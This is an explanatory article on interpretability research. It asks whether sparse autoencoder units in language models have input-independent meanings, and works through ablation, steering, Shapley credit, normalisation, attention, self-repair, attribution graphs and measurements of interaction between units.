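# Does a unit's activation mean the same thing on every input when units interact?

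## What could it mean for an activation value to mean the same thing on every input?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list on. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's activation vector at that layer. A language model has one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have to choose coordinates in which to describe these vectors. A unit is any single coordinate in such a description, and its activation value is the number it takes at one position in one input.

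Suppose a unit has an activation value of 4 in two different sentences. Unit-by-unit explanations usually treat the two values as equivalent, so that one label for the unit applies wherever it is active. Whether they are equivalent depends on what we want to learn from an activation value, and the word "meaning" covers several quite different possibilities.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

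The most obvious units are neurons, the coordinates that come with the network's architecture. A single label describes some of them well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites neurons that respond to curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This happens when a property is a distributed feature, a pattern over many neurons rather than in any single one. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activation vectors.

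In a layer of two neurons, one property might add (0.6, 0.8) to the activation vector and another might add (0.8, −0.6). The two directions are perpendicular, so the full vector distinguishes the properties, but each neuron responds to both. A value of 0.6 on the first neuron could come from the first property at full strength or from the second at three-quarters strength. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such a rotation is enough to make neurons polysemantic. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and their directions have to overlap, also makes neurons polysemantic. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much rotation and superposition each contribute in a trained model.

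A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model in order to find better units than the neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, which they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. An encoder computes an activation value for every unit i from the activation vector x:

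zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the unit's decoder direction, which is the same for every input. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the size of the activation values, and the second penalty pushes most of the values to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million units. In all three, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. The units also differ from the model's neurons. In the smallest SAE, with about a million units, 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3.

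### The hope of reading one unit at a time

A dictionary of 34 million units contains more than 500 trillion pairs. Even the 300 or so units active on one token form about 45,000 pairs. If each unit's meaning depended on which others were active, the full explanation would be too long for anyone to write or read.

*Toy Models of Superposition* lists "decomposability" among the properties that reverse engineering needs: a description in terms of features that one can understand independently. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) turn this into a condition called independent additivity. The explanation of a whole code z should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its parts zᵢ, or e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ). When the explanations are words, the sum is a string of adjectives, as when "big" and "blue" describe a big blue ball. They want the condition to hold for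 interventions too, so that someone who changes one unit can understand the result without looking at the other units.

Ayonrinde and colleagues observe that any linear decoder automatically meets the condition. This is true of the reconstruction x̂, which is a sum with one term per unit. But x̂ stands for a vector in the middle of the network, and people mostly want to explain the network's output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) object in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that a linear decoder does not settle whether separate effects predict a joint effect, because later computation can make them reinforce or suppress one another.

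### What turns a unit on, what it adds, and what it does

An activation value can indicate what the input contains. For example, the strongest activations of one unit in Claude 3 Sonnet are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand passages on which the unit was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). High activations went with high ratings, while lower ones also occurred on other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. So the value describes the input fairly consistently, provided that we read a weak activation more loosely than a strong one. The researchers found it hard to quantify the converse, which is how reliably the unit is active when a text is about the bridge.

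Another answer is that the value specifies what the unit adds to the activation vector, namely zᵢdᵢ. This is constant by construction, so a value of 4 adds 4dᵢ in both a travel guide and a chess column. If this were all that meaning required, every SAE with a linear decoder would pass the test, and passing would tell us nothing about behaviour. We can use the model's weights to predict how the unit's contribution affects the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each decoder direction with the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token, to list the tokens that the unit should promote. It treats these separately from the tokens that the unit recognises in the input, and uses an intervention to turn any such prediction into a causal claim.

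The remaining sense is the downstream effect, or how the output changes when the unit changes. Experimenters can measure it by ablation or steering. In ablation, they remove the unit's contribution by setting its activation value to zero or to some reference average, then run the rest of the network. In steering, they add a multiple of the decoder direction or clamp the unit to a chosen strength. Both methods require choosing a readout, the output quantity used to measure the effect. Common readouts are a logit (the raw score of one candidate token), the difference between two logits, a probability, or some distance between the next-token distributions before and after the change.

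Templeton and colleagues separately tested what activates a "code error" unit and how the unit affects the model's output. The unit was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on a typo in English prose. They point out that these tests support only a claim about what activates the unit. To test its influence, they ran a steering experiment in which they gave the model a correct program and clamped the unit to three times its maximum. The model then produced an invented error message.

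A unit's downstream effect can vary even when everything on the input side and in the decoder stays the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that the decoder determines the immediate change from removing a unit, but not how that change propagates through the later layers. For example, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active unit in turn and measured the effect on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to that of "Albany". Only three of the ten most active units were among the ten with the largest effects. A "California" unit ranked 97th by activation but in the top five by effect. When the correct completion was instead the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the California unit made little difference.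 Templeton and colleagues call the case somewhat cherry-picked, and the measured logits changed along with the question (the expected answer was now "Boston"), so the example is little more than an illustration.

Systematic evidence comes from *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026). Noël trained SAEs on two of Google's small Gemma models, ablated the same units at up to six of the tokens where each was active, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each ablation moved the next-token distribution. Differences between positions within a single unit made up 67.4% of the variance in this effect, more than the choice of unit and the choice of SAE together. The activation's size, its rank and its relative position in the text jointly explained about half a percent of those differences, so a unit's activation value was almost no help in predicting where removing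 it would matter. The differences may come from other units of the same SAE, but the preceding tokens and the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct also vary between positions and could be responsible. The result comes from a single-author preprint on one family of models.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the effect of an intervention cannot, in general, be inferred from activations, however much data one has. Natural inputs only reveal how the output behaves for combinations of activations that occur, and an intervention may produce a combination that never does. In their simplest example, two coordinates always have the same value, and the output copies the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of exactly 1, but editing that coordinate alone does not change the output.

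The gap is large in practice. On four pairs of a model and an SAE, such regressions predicted the right sign for 17 to 35% of the single-unit ablations that had any effect, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients. Many of the units were never active at the one position the regression used, so some of the regressions' failures were predictions of no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

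Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding distinction for labels in *Position*, a paper on what causal inference requires of interpretability. Testing a description on new text can show that it predicts when a unit is active, but this does not confirm the unit's causal role. Generalizing from a successful intervention on one prompt to other prompts also needs a model of what depends on what.

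### Additivity and interaction

A toy network with two units is enough to show how an effect can depend on its surroundings. Let a and b each be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and let the readout be

y = 2a + b + 3ab

Write g(a, b) for the value of y. There are four cases.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

Removing a lowers y by 2 when b is off (from 2 to 0) and by 5 when b is on (from 6 to 1). The activation value of a was 1 in both cases. If a is an SAE unit, its contribution to the activation vector was also the same, and only its effect on the output changed.

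Two units are additive, for a given readout, if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is whatever is left over:

g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3

When b turns on, a's effect changes by 3 (5 − 2), and when a turns on, b's effect also changes by 3 (4 − 1). Interaction is therefore symmetric and is a property of the pair. If the formula were y = 2a + b, the interaction would be zero, and "a adds 2" would be true on every input.

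Ma and colleagues apply the same four-term difference to real networks. They take the most active SAE units on a prompt, keep the contributions of some and remove those of the others, hold the rest of the activation vector constant, and record the readout. They calculate the interaction between units i and j with a fixed set of other units kept. When there are more than two units, the choice of that set matters because a third unit can change how strongly the first two interact. They also prove that the units' effects are additive, with no interactions, if the readout is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the activation vector over the states tested. Interactions in real networks come from operations that are not affine.

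The coefficient of a depends on the choice of baseline for b. It is 2 in the formula above. Let c = 1 − b, so that c is on exactly when b is off. The same function becomes y = 1 + 5a − c − 3ac, and the coefficient of a is now 5, although the network hasn't changed. The interaction term still has size 3. We therefore can't treat the 2 as a's true meaning and 3ab as a correction to it. Experimenters also have to choose a baseline when they decide whether to set a removed unit to zero or to its average.

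Whether two units interact also depends on the readout, so a claim that they interact is incomplete unless it names one. Suppose that two units each raise the logit of a "yes" answer by 2, from a starting point of −4. Their effects on the logit are additive, but their effects on the probability are not. Either unit alone raises the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 12%, and adding the other raises it from 12% to 50%. Each unit therefore adds about 10 percentage points alone and 38 when the other is already active.

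### Who gets the credit on a single input?

An interaction also makes it unclear how much each unit contributes to the output on a single input. When both units are on, y = 6. Removing a lowers y by 5, and removing b lowers it by 4. These reductions add up to 9 rather than 6 because removing either unit also removes the interaction, so its contribution of 3 is counted twice. If we instead start with both units off, turning on a alone gives 2 and turning on b alone gives 1. These add up to only 3 because neither includes the interaction.

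The Shapley value is a compromise from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. A unit's Shapley value is the amount it adds when switched on, averaged over all possible orders of switching the units on one at a time. If a comes first, it adds 2 and b then adds 4. If b comes first, it adds 1 and a then adds 5. The averages are 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b, which sum to the total of 6, as a division of credit should. The method splits the interaction of 3 equally between the two units.

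| Question about a, with both units on | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far would y fall if a alone were missing? | 5 |
| How much would a produce by itself? | 2 |
| What is a's share, if the shares must sum to y? | 3.5 |

All three answers are correct. The 5 is the right figure for predicting the effect of ablating a on this input, and the 2 is the right figure for judging whether a suffices on its own. The 3.5 is for dividing the output among the units. No experiment on this network would show a change of 3.5, since y only takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 6.

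But each figure depends on b. The 5 is a's contribution when b is on, the 2 is its contribution when b is off, and the 3.5 is the average of the two. On an input where b is off, a is the only unit left to credit, so its Shapley value is 2. The same activation value of a therefore gets a credit of 3.5 on one input and 2 on another, and a fairer rule for splitting the total does not prevent this.

Averaging over many inputs does not help either, because the average effect depends on the texts as well as the unit. If b is on in a fraction q of the inputs where a is on, the average effect of removing a is 2 + 3q. That is 2.3 in a collection of texts where b is rare (q = 0.1) and 4.7 in one where b is common (q = 0.9).

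What one can say of a on every input is "it adds 2, and 3 more if b is on". This is a perfectly good rule, but nobody can apply it without looking at b. (One could also introduce an extra unit for "a and b together", which would make the formula a plain sum and leave the network as it was.)

Interactions can also be negative, which makes removal effects too small. Suppose y = a + b − ab, so that either unit is enough to bring y to 1. When both are on, removing either one alone leaves y unchanged, so an experimenter who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. More generally, when several units carry overlapping information, removing one leaves the others in place and understates the group's effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, gives this as a reason to prefer steering to ablation. In a preliminary check, ablating a single unit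 rarely changed behaviour known to be tied to that unit. Redundancy between units may not fully explain that result, since the same information is often available at other tokens too.

### A unit's own curve is a separate matter

If units can only be on or off, every departure from a plain sum is an interaction. Real activation values vary in strength, so the output can also curve in response to a single unit, which is easy to confuse with an interaction. In y = a² + b, raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3, whatever the value of b. An a of 2 contributes 4 on every input, and a reader who knows this curve could interpret any value of a without knowing b.

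The definition of interaction extends to this case. Compare the values a and b with baselines a₀ and b₀:

g(a, b) − g(a, b₀) − g(a₀, b) + g(a₀, b₀)

This expression is zero for all values of a and b exactly when g is the sum of a function of a and a function of b. Either function can have any shape. For example, the expression is zero everywhere for y = a² + b. For y = 2a + b + 3ab, it is 3(a − a₀)(b − b₀), even though y is linear in a, with slope 2 + 3b, when b is held constant.

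Steering experiments on single units mostly measure how the effect varies with the unit's activation value. Guo and colleagues predicted the result of steering from the gradient at the starting point, which assumes a linear response. The prediction was almost exact for small steps. At a displacement matched to the unit's maximum observed activation, it still had the right sign in nearly all cases, but at five times that displacement it was off by more than half its own size for most units. Templeton and colleagues went further still when they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge unit to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such experiments change only one unit and leave the rest of the vector as the prompt set it. They can show that doubling the activation value need not double the effect, but finding out whether b changes the effect of a requires varying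 b.

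## Why do units interact when the decoder is linear?

Removing an SAE unit only subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation vector, whichever other units are active. If experimenters select a group of units, keep a subset S and remove the others, the edited vector is

h(S) = h₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the units in S

h₀ contains everything in the vector that the edits don't change, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. This step only adds vectors, so any interaction must arise later, in the computation from the edited vector to the readout.

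### When effects have to add

Suppose that the readout is an affine function of the edited vector, y = c + w · h. Substituting h(S) gives

y = c + w · h₀ + Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Each retained unit then adds zᵢ(w · dᵢ), regardless of which other units are retained. A unit with an activation of 4 and w · dᵢ = 0.5 adds 2. This is essentially Ma and colleagues' whole proof that an affine readout rules out interactions. They also checked the result on three language models, replacing each model's output with a linear readout of the edited vector. For the median prompt, interactions accounted for less than a trillionth of the variation, which is rounding error.

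The condition only has to hold for the vectors that the experiment produces. Switching 16 units on and off changes the vector along at most 16 dimensions, in a space that typically has thousands, so the network may be nonlinear elsewhere without affecting the result. Even if the units' effects are additive on every input, a unit can still have different effects on different inputs, because w may change from one input to the next. For example, an activation of 4 could add 2 on one input and subtract 1 on another.

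Part of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is affine. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a unit's contribution at layer 12 is still one term in the sum at the last layer. The unembedding then produces the logits by matrix multiplication. If units affected the logits only by this route, their effects would add. But a normalisation step comes just before the unembedding, and later layers also take the stream as input to MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately, and to attention, which moves information between tokens. None of these operations is affine, so the units' effects need not add.

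### Thresholds and gates

A neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and receives 0.8 from each of two units when they are active. With neither unit active the sum is −1, and with one it is −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. With both active, the sum and the output are 0.6. The interaction is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6, the neuron's entire output.

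With a bias of 0, the same neuron would output 0.8 for either unit and 1.6 for both, with no interaction. A ReLU is affine on each side of its threshold, so it only produces interactions when the tested states lie on both sides. The interaction can also be negative. If the bias is 0 and the second unit contributes −0.8 instead, the neuron outputs 0.8 for the first unit alone and 0 in every other case. The second unit then changes the neuron's output only when the first is active, by cancelling the first unit's contribution completely.

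Neurons usually receive input from many units at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines crosscoders, which are SAEs whose units reconstruct the activation vectors of several layers together. In a small model that writes simple stories, the unit with the largest contribution to a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total, ignoring signs. When the researchers kept only that unit for each neuron and token in one layer, they retained about 10% of the performance of the full set of units. They derive an interaction measure for ReLU neurons from the size of the smaller contributions. The measure is an upper bound that overstates the interaction because it also counts contributions that would simply add.

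Many current models use gated MLPs instead, including the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in Ma and colleagues' main experiments. Each neuron of a gated MLP computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth curve to one of them (the gate) and multiplies it by the other. Ignore the curve for a moment, and suppose that unit a adds 2 to the gate and unit b adds 3 to the other sum, both of which start at 0. Either unit alone gives a product of 0, and both give 6. If the two sums start at 1 instead, the output is

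(1 + 2a)(1 + 3b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 6ab

and the interaction is still 6. Unlike a ReLU, a product has no region in which two units that feed different factors stop interacting. They become additive only if something holds one of the factors constant. (Some researchers build layers that consist entirely of such products, because the interaction strengths can then be calculated from the weights.) A single unit that feeds both sums only curves its own response.

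### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each block and again before the unembedding. The usual methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, both divide by a factor that depends on the whole vector.

Suppose the standard length is 1 and one unit contributes 3 along the first axis. If the vector contains nothing else, it is rescaled to (1, 0), and a readout along the first axis gives 1.0. If another unit contributes 4 along the second axis, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8), so the same readout gives 0.6. The second unit contributes nothing along the first axis, but it reduces the first unit's effect there by 40%.

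Two units interact at a threshold only if they feed the same neuron, but normalisation makes every unit interact with every other. Each interaction is usually small, because most of the vector's length comes from its other components. If the vector also contains a fixed component of 12 along a third axis, adding the second unit raises the length from about 12.4 to 13, and the readout falls by about 5%. But many such changes can add up, and they affect every readout, including those along directions unrelated to the units that changed.

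### Attention

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each possible source token. The dot product of the query and a source's key is that source's score. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, called its attention pattern, and adds up the information from the sources in proportion to these weights.

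A unit can therefore affect what information an attention head moves or where the head attends. The attention score is bilinear, meaning it contains a product for every pairing of a unit at the current token with a unit at the source token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* breaks the space of queries and keys into interpretable components and finds that high scores arise when query and key features align.

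Suppose an attention head gives two earlier tokens equal weight, 0.5 each. A unit v at the first token would add 2 to some logit if that token had the head's full weight, so it adds 1. Suppose also that unit a at the current token and unit b at the first token together raise the first token's score by 2.2, though neither changes it alone. The first token's weight rises to 0.9, and v now adds 1.8, although its activation and decoder direction haven't changed. This interaction involves three units at two positions, so an experiment that varies only the units at one token would miss part of it. Because the weights sum to 1, a unit that raises the second token's score would also reduce v's effect on the logit.

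### Later layers that compensate for a removal

Ablating a whole component, such as a head or layer, can also change what other components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which researchers call self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token through the residual stream alone. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If replacing its output with the one it produces on unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

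They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete, and for a single head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes ablating the head even improved the prediction. Later layers therefore don't restore a fixed share, such as 70%, of a late head's effect.

Some self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller factor and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and later blocks don't respond, then

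change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from another text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

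They estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and elsewhere as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, that would be either 0.15 or 0.09. They also limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and advise readers to treat the figure as directional. The estimate shows that normalisation matters, but it isn't precise enough to use for correcting an ablation result.

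Another source is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. In Rushing and Nanda's example, component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N responds by adding −0.7x. P's direct effect is x, but removing P also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They traced much of this erasure to small sets of neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron, out of about 11,000, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

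This need not be a response to damage, since N already subtracts without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a correction mechanism that operates several times on nearly every token in ordinary processing.

Backup components contribute little until something else is missing. The best-known case is a circuit that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the finding that when researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name, a backup head takes over and heads that had opposed the name weaken. In the toy formula y = a + b − ab, b acts as the backup because it matters only once a is off. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by ranking components by how much their ablation effects grow after a primary set is removed.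 The paper shows that this growth is a sum of interactions with the removed set, and that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

Self-repair makes two SAE units at the same layer interact when the fraction cancelled depends on what else is active. If N instead always cancelled exactly 70% of whatever arrived from P's layer, every unit there would keep 30% of its direct effect, and the effects would still add. Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that the fraction often does depend on what else is active, since no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of one Pythia head on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They removed heads rather than SAE units, but removing an SAE unit changes the same residual stream, and that change passes through the same later neurons and normalisation.

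Ablation can also exaggerate interactions by producing activation vectors that no real input would. Ma and colleagues found that halving each removed contribution made the response more nearly additive in eight of nine settings, as expected, since a curved function is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Interactions also accounted for a smaller share of the variation at late layers than at early ones in eight of nine comparisons. Arbitrary rotations of the SAE's coordinates showed this decline equally often, so part of it comes from there being fewer layers left to pass through, rather than from better units.

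### Transcoders: a fixed connection between units

An SAE unit before an MLP affects a unit after it through thousands of neurons, and the slope of each neuron depends on the input. The effect of one unit on the other can therefore change with the input, which makes it hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a unit for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this unit activates a certain later unit, but it wouldn't show whether it always does, or whether a unit for English surnames would do the same.

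Their solution is the transcoder, a wide network with one hidden layer and few active units, which they train to imitate an MLP. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. Each transcoder unit has an encoder direction eⱼ, which determines how strongly it responds to the MLP's input, and a decoder direction dⱼ, which it adds to the output. The contribution of unit i to a unit j in a later layer, at the same token and through the residual stream, is

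zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product is fixed after training, so only zᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, zᵢ contributes 2 to unit j on every input where zᵢ is 4.

Unit-by-unit explanations need a constant effect like this one, but it applies to the sum that enters unit j, not to j's activation. Unit j still has a threshold, and whether an extra 2 is enough to cross it depends on the other contributions. The original MLP has not changed either. For a path through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues obtain a similar formula multiplied by the head's attention score on that input, so the connection itself varies.

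### Attribution graphs: linear effects on one input

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these units replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. To match the original more closely, the paper builds a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. This model also uses the new units in place of the MLPs, but it holds all attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model on that prompt, and adds a fixed correction for the reconstruction error. Its activations and outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly.

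Freezing works because it removes the dependence on other units that made these operations nonlinear. With a fixed attention pattern, a head computes a weighted sum with constant weights, and with a fixed normalisation factor, rescaling is division by a constant. The influence of a source unit s on a target unit t is then

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation value and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between them. These influences are the edges of an attribution graph, and together they sum to the target's input before its threshold. On the prompt in question, one can therefore look up how much of a unit's input came from each earlier unit, from the tokens and from the reconstruction error.

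Units still interact when the decoder is linear because they have thresholds. If two edges of 0.8 lead to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1, the graph shows two equal contributions to an output of 0.6, but removing either one reduces the output to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found units that work this way when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One of them responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and suppressing the units for either digit suppressed it too.

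Because an edge is computed with values frozen on one input, it can be misleading when applied to another. In the normalisation example, the first unit contributed 3 in both cases, but the readout was 0.6 when the second unit contributed 4 and 1.0 when that contribution was absent. Graphs built on these two inputs would have different frozen normalisation factors.

| | Second unit present | Second unit absent |
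|---|---|---|
| Readout from the first unit in the network | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Prediction with the factor frozen at 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prediction with the factor frozen at 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each frozen model is exact on its own input but wrong on the other. The same is true of the attention example, where the edge from v would be 1.0 on one input and 1.8 on another. Even on its own input, the graph predicts an intervention's result only if the intervention leaves the frozen quantities roughly unchanged.

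Ameisen and colleagues tested the accuracy of such predictions. One unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first unit. One layer after a perturbation, the replacement and the original model changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the change. They suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions in their case studies, so those tests could not reveal any effect that a unit has by changing those patterns.

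For some prompts, the attention pattern is most of what needs explaining. One example prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In simple models, attention heads do this by attending to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". But the attribution graph contains only direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction and doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the token B in the question, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

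Graphs also leave out inactive units by default, even when it matters that they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, units for familiar people suppress "can't answer" units, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show the "can't answer" units. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented name, Michael Batkin, for which they become active.

The part of an edge that runs only through the residual stream has the same weight on every input, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. But some large weights connect units that are never active together, so these weights have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by reweighting each connection according to how often and how strongly its two units are active together. The resulting connections are easier to interpret, but they depend on the texts used to measure this joint activity.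 The method also handles suppression poorly, because a unit is rarely active at the same time as one it suppresses.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), adds explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs, in terms of interactions between units. An attention score divides naturally among pairs of units, one at each token, so the number of possible terms grows with the square of the number of units.

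## Within one input, do the effects of active units add up?

Thresholds, products, normalisation and attention can all make SAE units interact. In a preprint from October 2026, Ma and colleagues measured how strongly the units interact on ordinary prompts. They removed many different combinations of units from the same activation vector and checked how well a sum of separate effects predicted the output.

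### Keeping some units and removing others

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues picked one layer and one token and found the 16 SAE units with the highest activation values there. They kept a random subset of the 16 units' contributions, removed the others and left the rest of the vector unchanged, so keeping all 16 gives back the model's original vector. This tests the model itself, whereas the simpler method of rebuilding the vector from the kept units alone would have tested the SAE's approximation.

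Sixteen units have 65,536 subsets, which is too many to run on every prompt. The researchers sampled 384 subsets, keeping each unit independently with probability one half. They used 256 subsets to fit simple models of the readout and the other 128 to test them. The first-order model has a constant and one coefficient per unit, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.

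The main experiments cover Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with SAEs that other groups released. The six short tasks are repeating a name, choosing the right form of a verb, choosing a pronoun for the subject of a biography, completing a factual statement, naming the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and comparing two numbers. The readout is always a logit or the difference between two logits.

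### The share that a sum cannot explain

Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR. For a model with interactions among at most r units,

SARᵣ = (mean squared error of the best such model) / (variance of the readout over subsets)

SAR₁ is therefore 0 if the units' effects add exactly, and 1 if the best additive model predicts no better than a constant. The toy network y = 2a + b + 3ab falls between these extremes. Its best additive model is −0.75 + 3.5a + 2.5b.

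| a | b | y | Best additive model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

The variance of y over the four states is 5.1875 and the mean squared error is 0.5625, so SAR₁ is about 0.11. The additive model explains 89% of the variation, even though a's effect is 2 when b is off and 5 when b is on. Its coefficient for a is 3.5, the average of those two effects.

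Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions. If the experimenter keeps each unit independently with probability p, then

SARᵣ = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (average interaction of B)² / variance

The sum runs over all groups B with more than r units, where |B| is the number of units in B. For a pair, the interaction is the usual four-term difference, averaged over the possible states of the other units. The toy network has one pair with an interaction of 3. At p = 1/2, its term is (1/4)² × 3² = 0.5625, which matches the squared error in the table. Curvature in a single unit's effect contributes nothing, because each unit is either fully present or absent.

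The formula also shows that SAR depends on how the experimenter samples. If each unit stays with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, the toy network's SAR₁ falls to about 0.06, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.02, although the interaction is still 3. The variance divides into separate shares like this only if units are sampled independently. The weighting that would make the additive model's coefficients equal the Shapley values doesn't meet this condition, because it gives more weight to very small and very large subsets, which makes the presence of one unit correlate with the presence of another.

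### How a small residual can hide an unstable unit

SAR₁ compares the interactions with all the variation in the readout, including variation from units that have nothing to do with them. Suppose we add a third unit to the toy network:

y = 2a + b + 3ab + 10c

The new unit adds 25 to the variance and doesn't change the interaction, so SAR₁ falls from 0.11 to 0.019. But unit a still adds 2 on some subsets and 5 on others. If a readout is 1 when two units are both on and 0 otherwise, neither unit has any effect without the other, but SAR₁ is still only one third.

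We can use the theorem to convert SAR₁ into a statement about individual units. With p = 1/2, take each unit's average effect over subsets and the variance of its effect around that average. Adding up over the units,

(sum of the variances) / (sum of the squared average effects) ≥ 2 × SAR₁ / (1 − SAR₁)

The factor of 2 appears because a pair's interaction is counted once in the residual but changes the effects of both units. The two sides are equal if no interaction involves more than two units. In the two-unit network, the left side is (2.25 + 2.25) / (12.25 + 6.25) = 0.24. Its square root is 0.49, so the units' effects vary by about half their typical size. If SAR₁ is 0.05, an additive model explains 95% of the readout's variation, but the units' effects still vary by at least 32% of their typical size.

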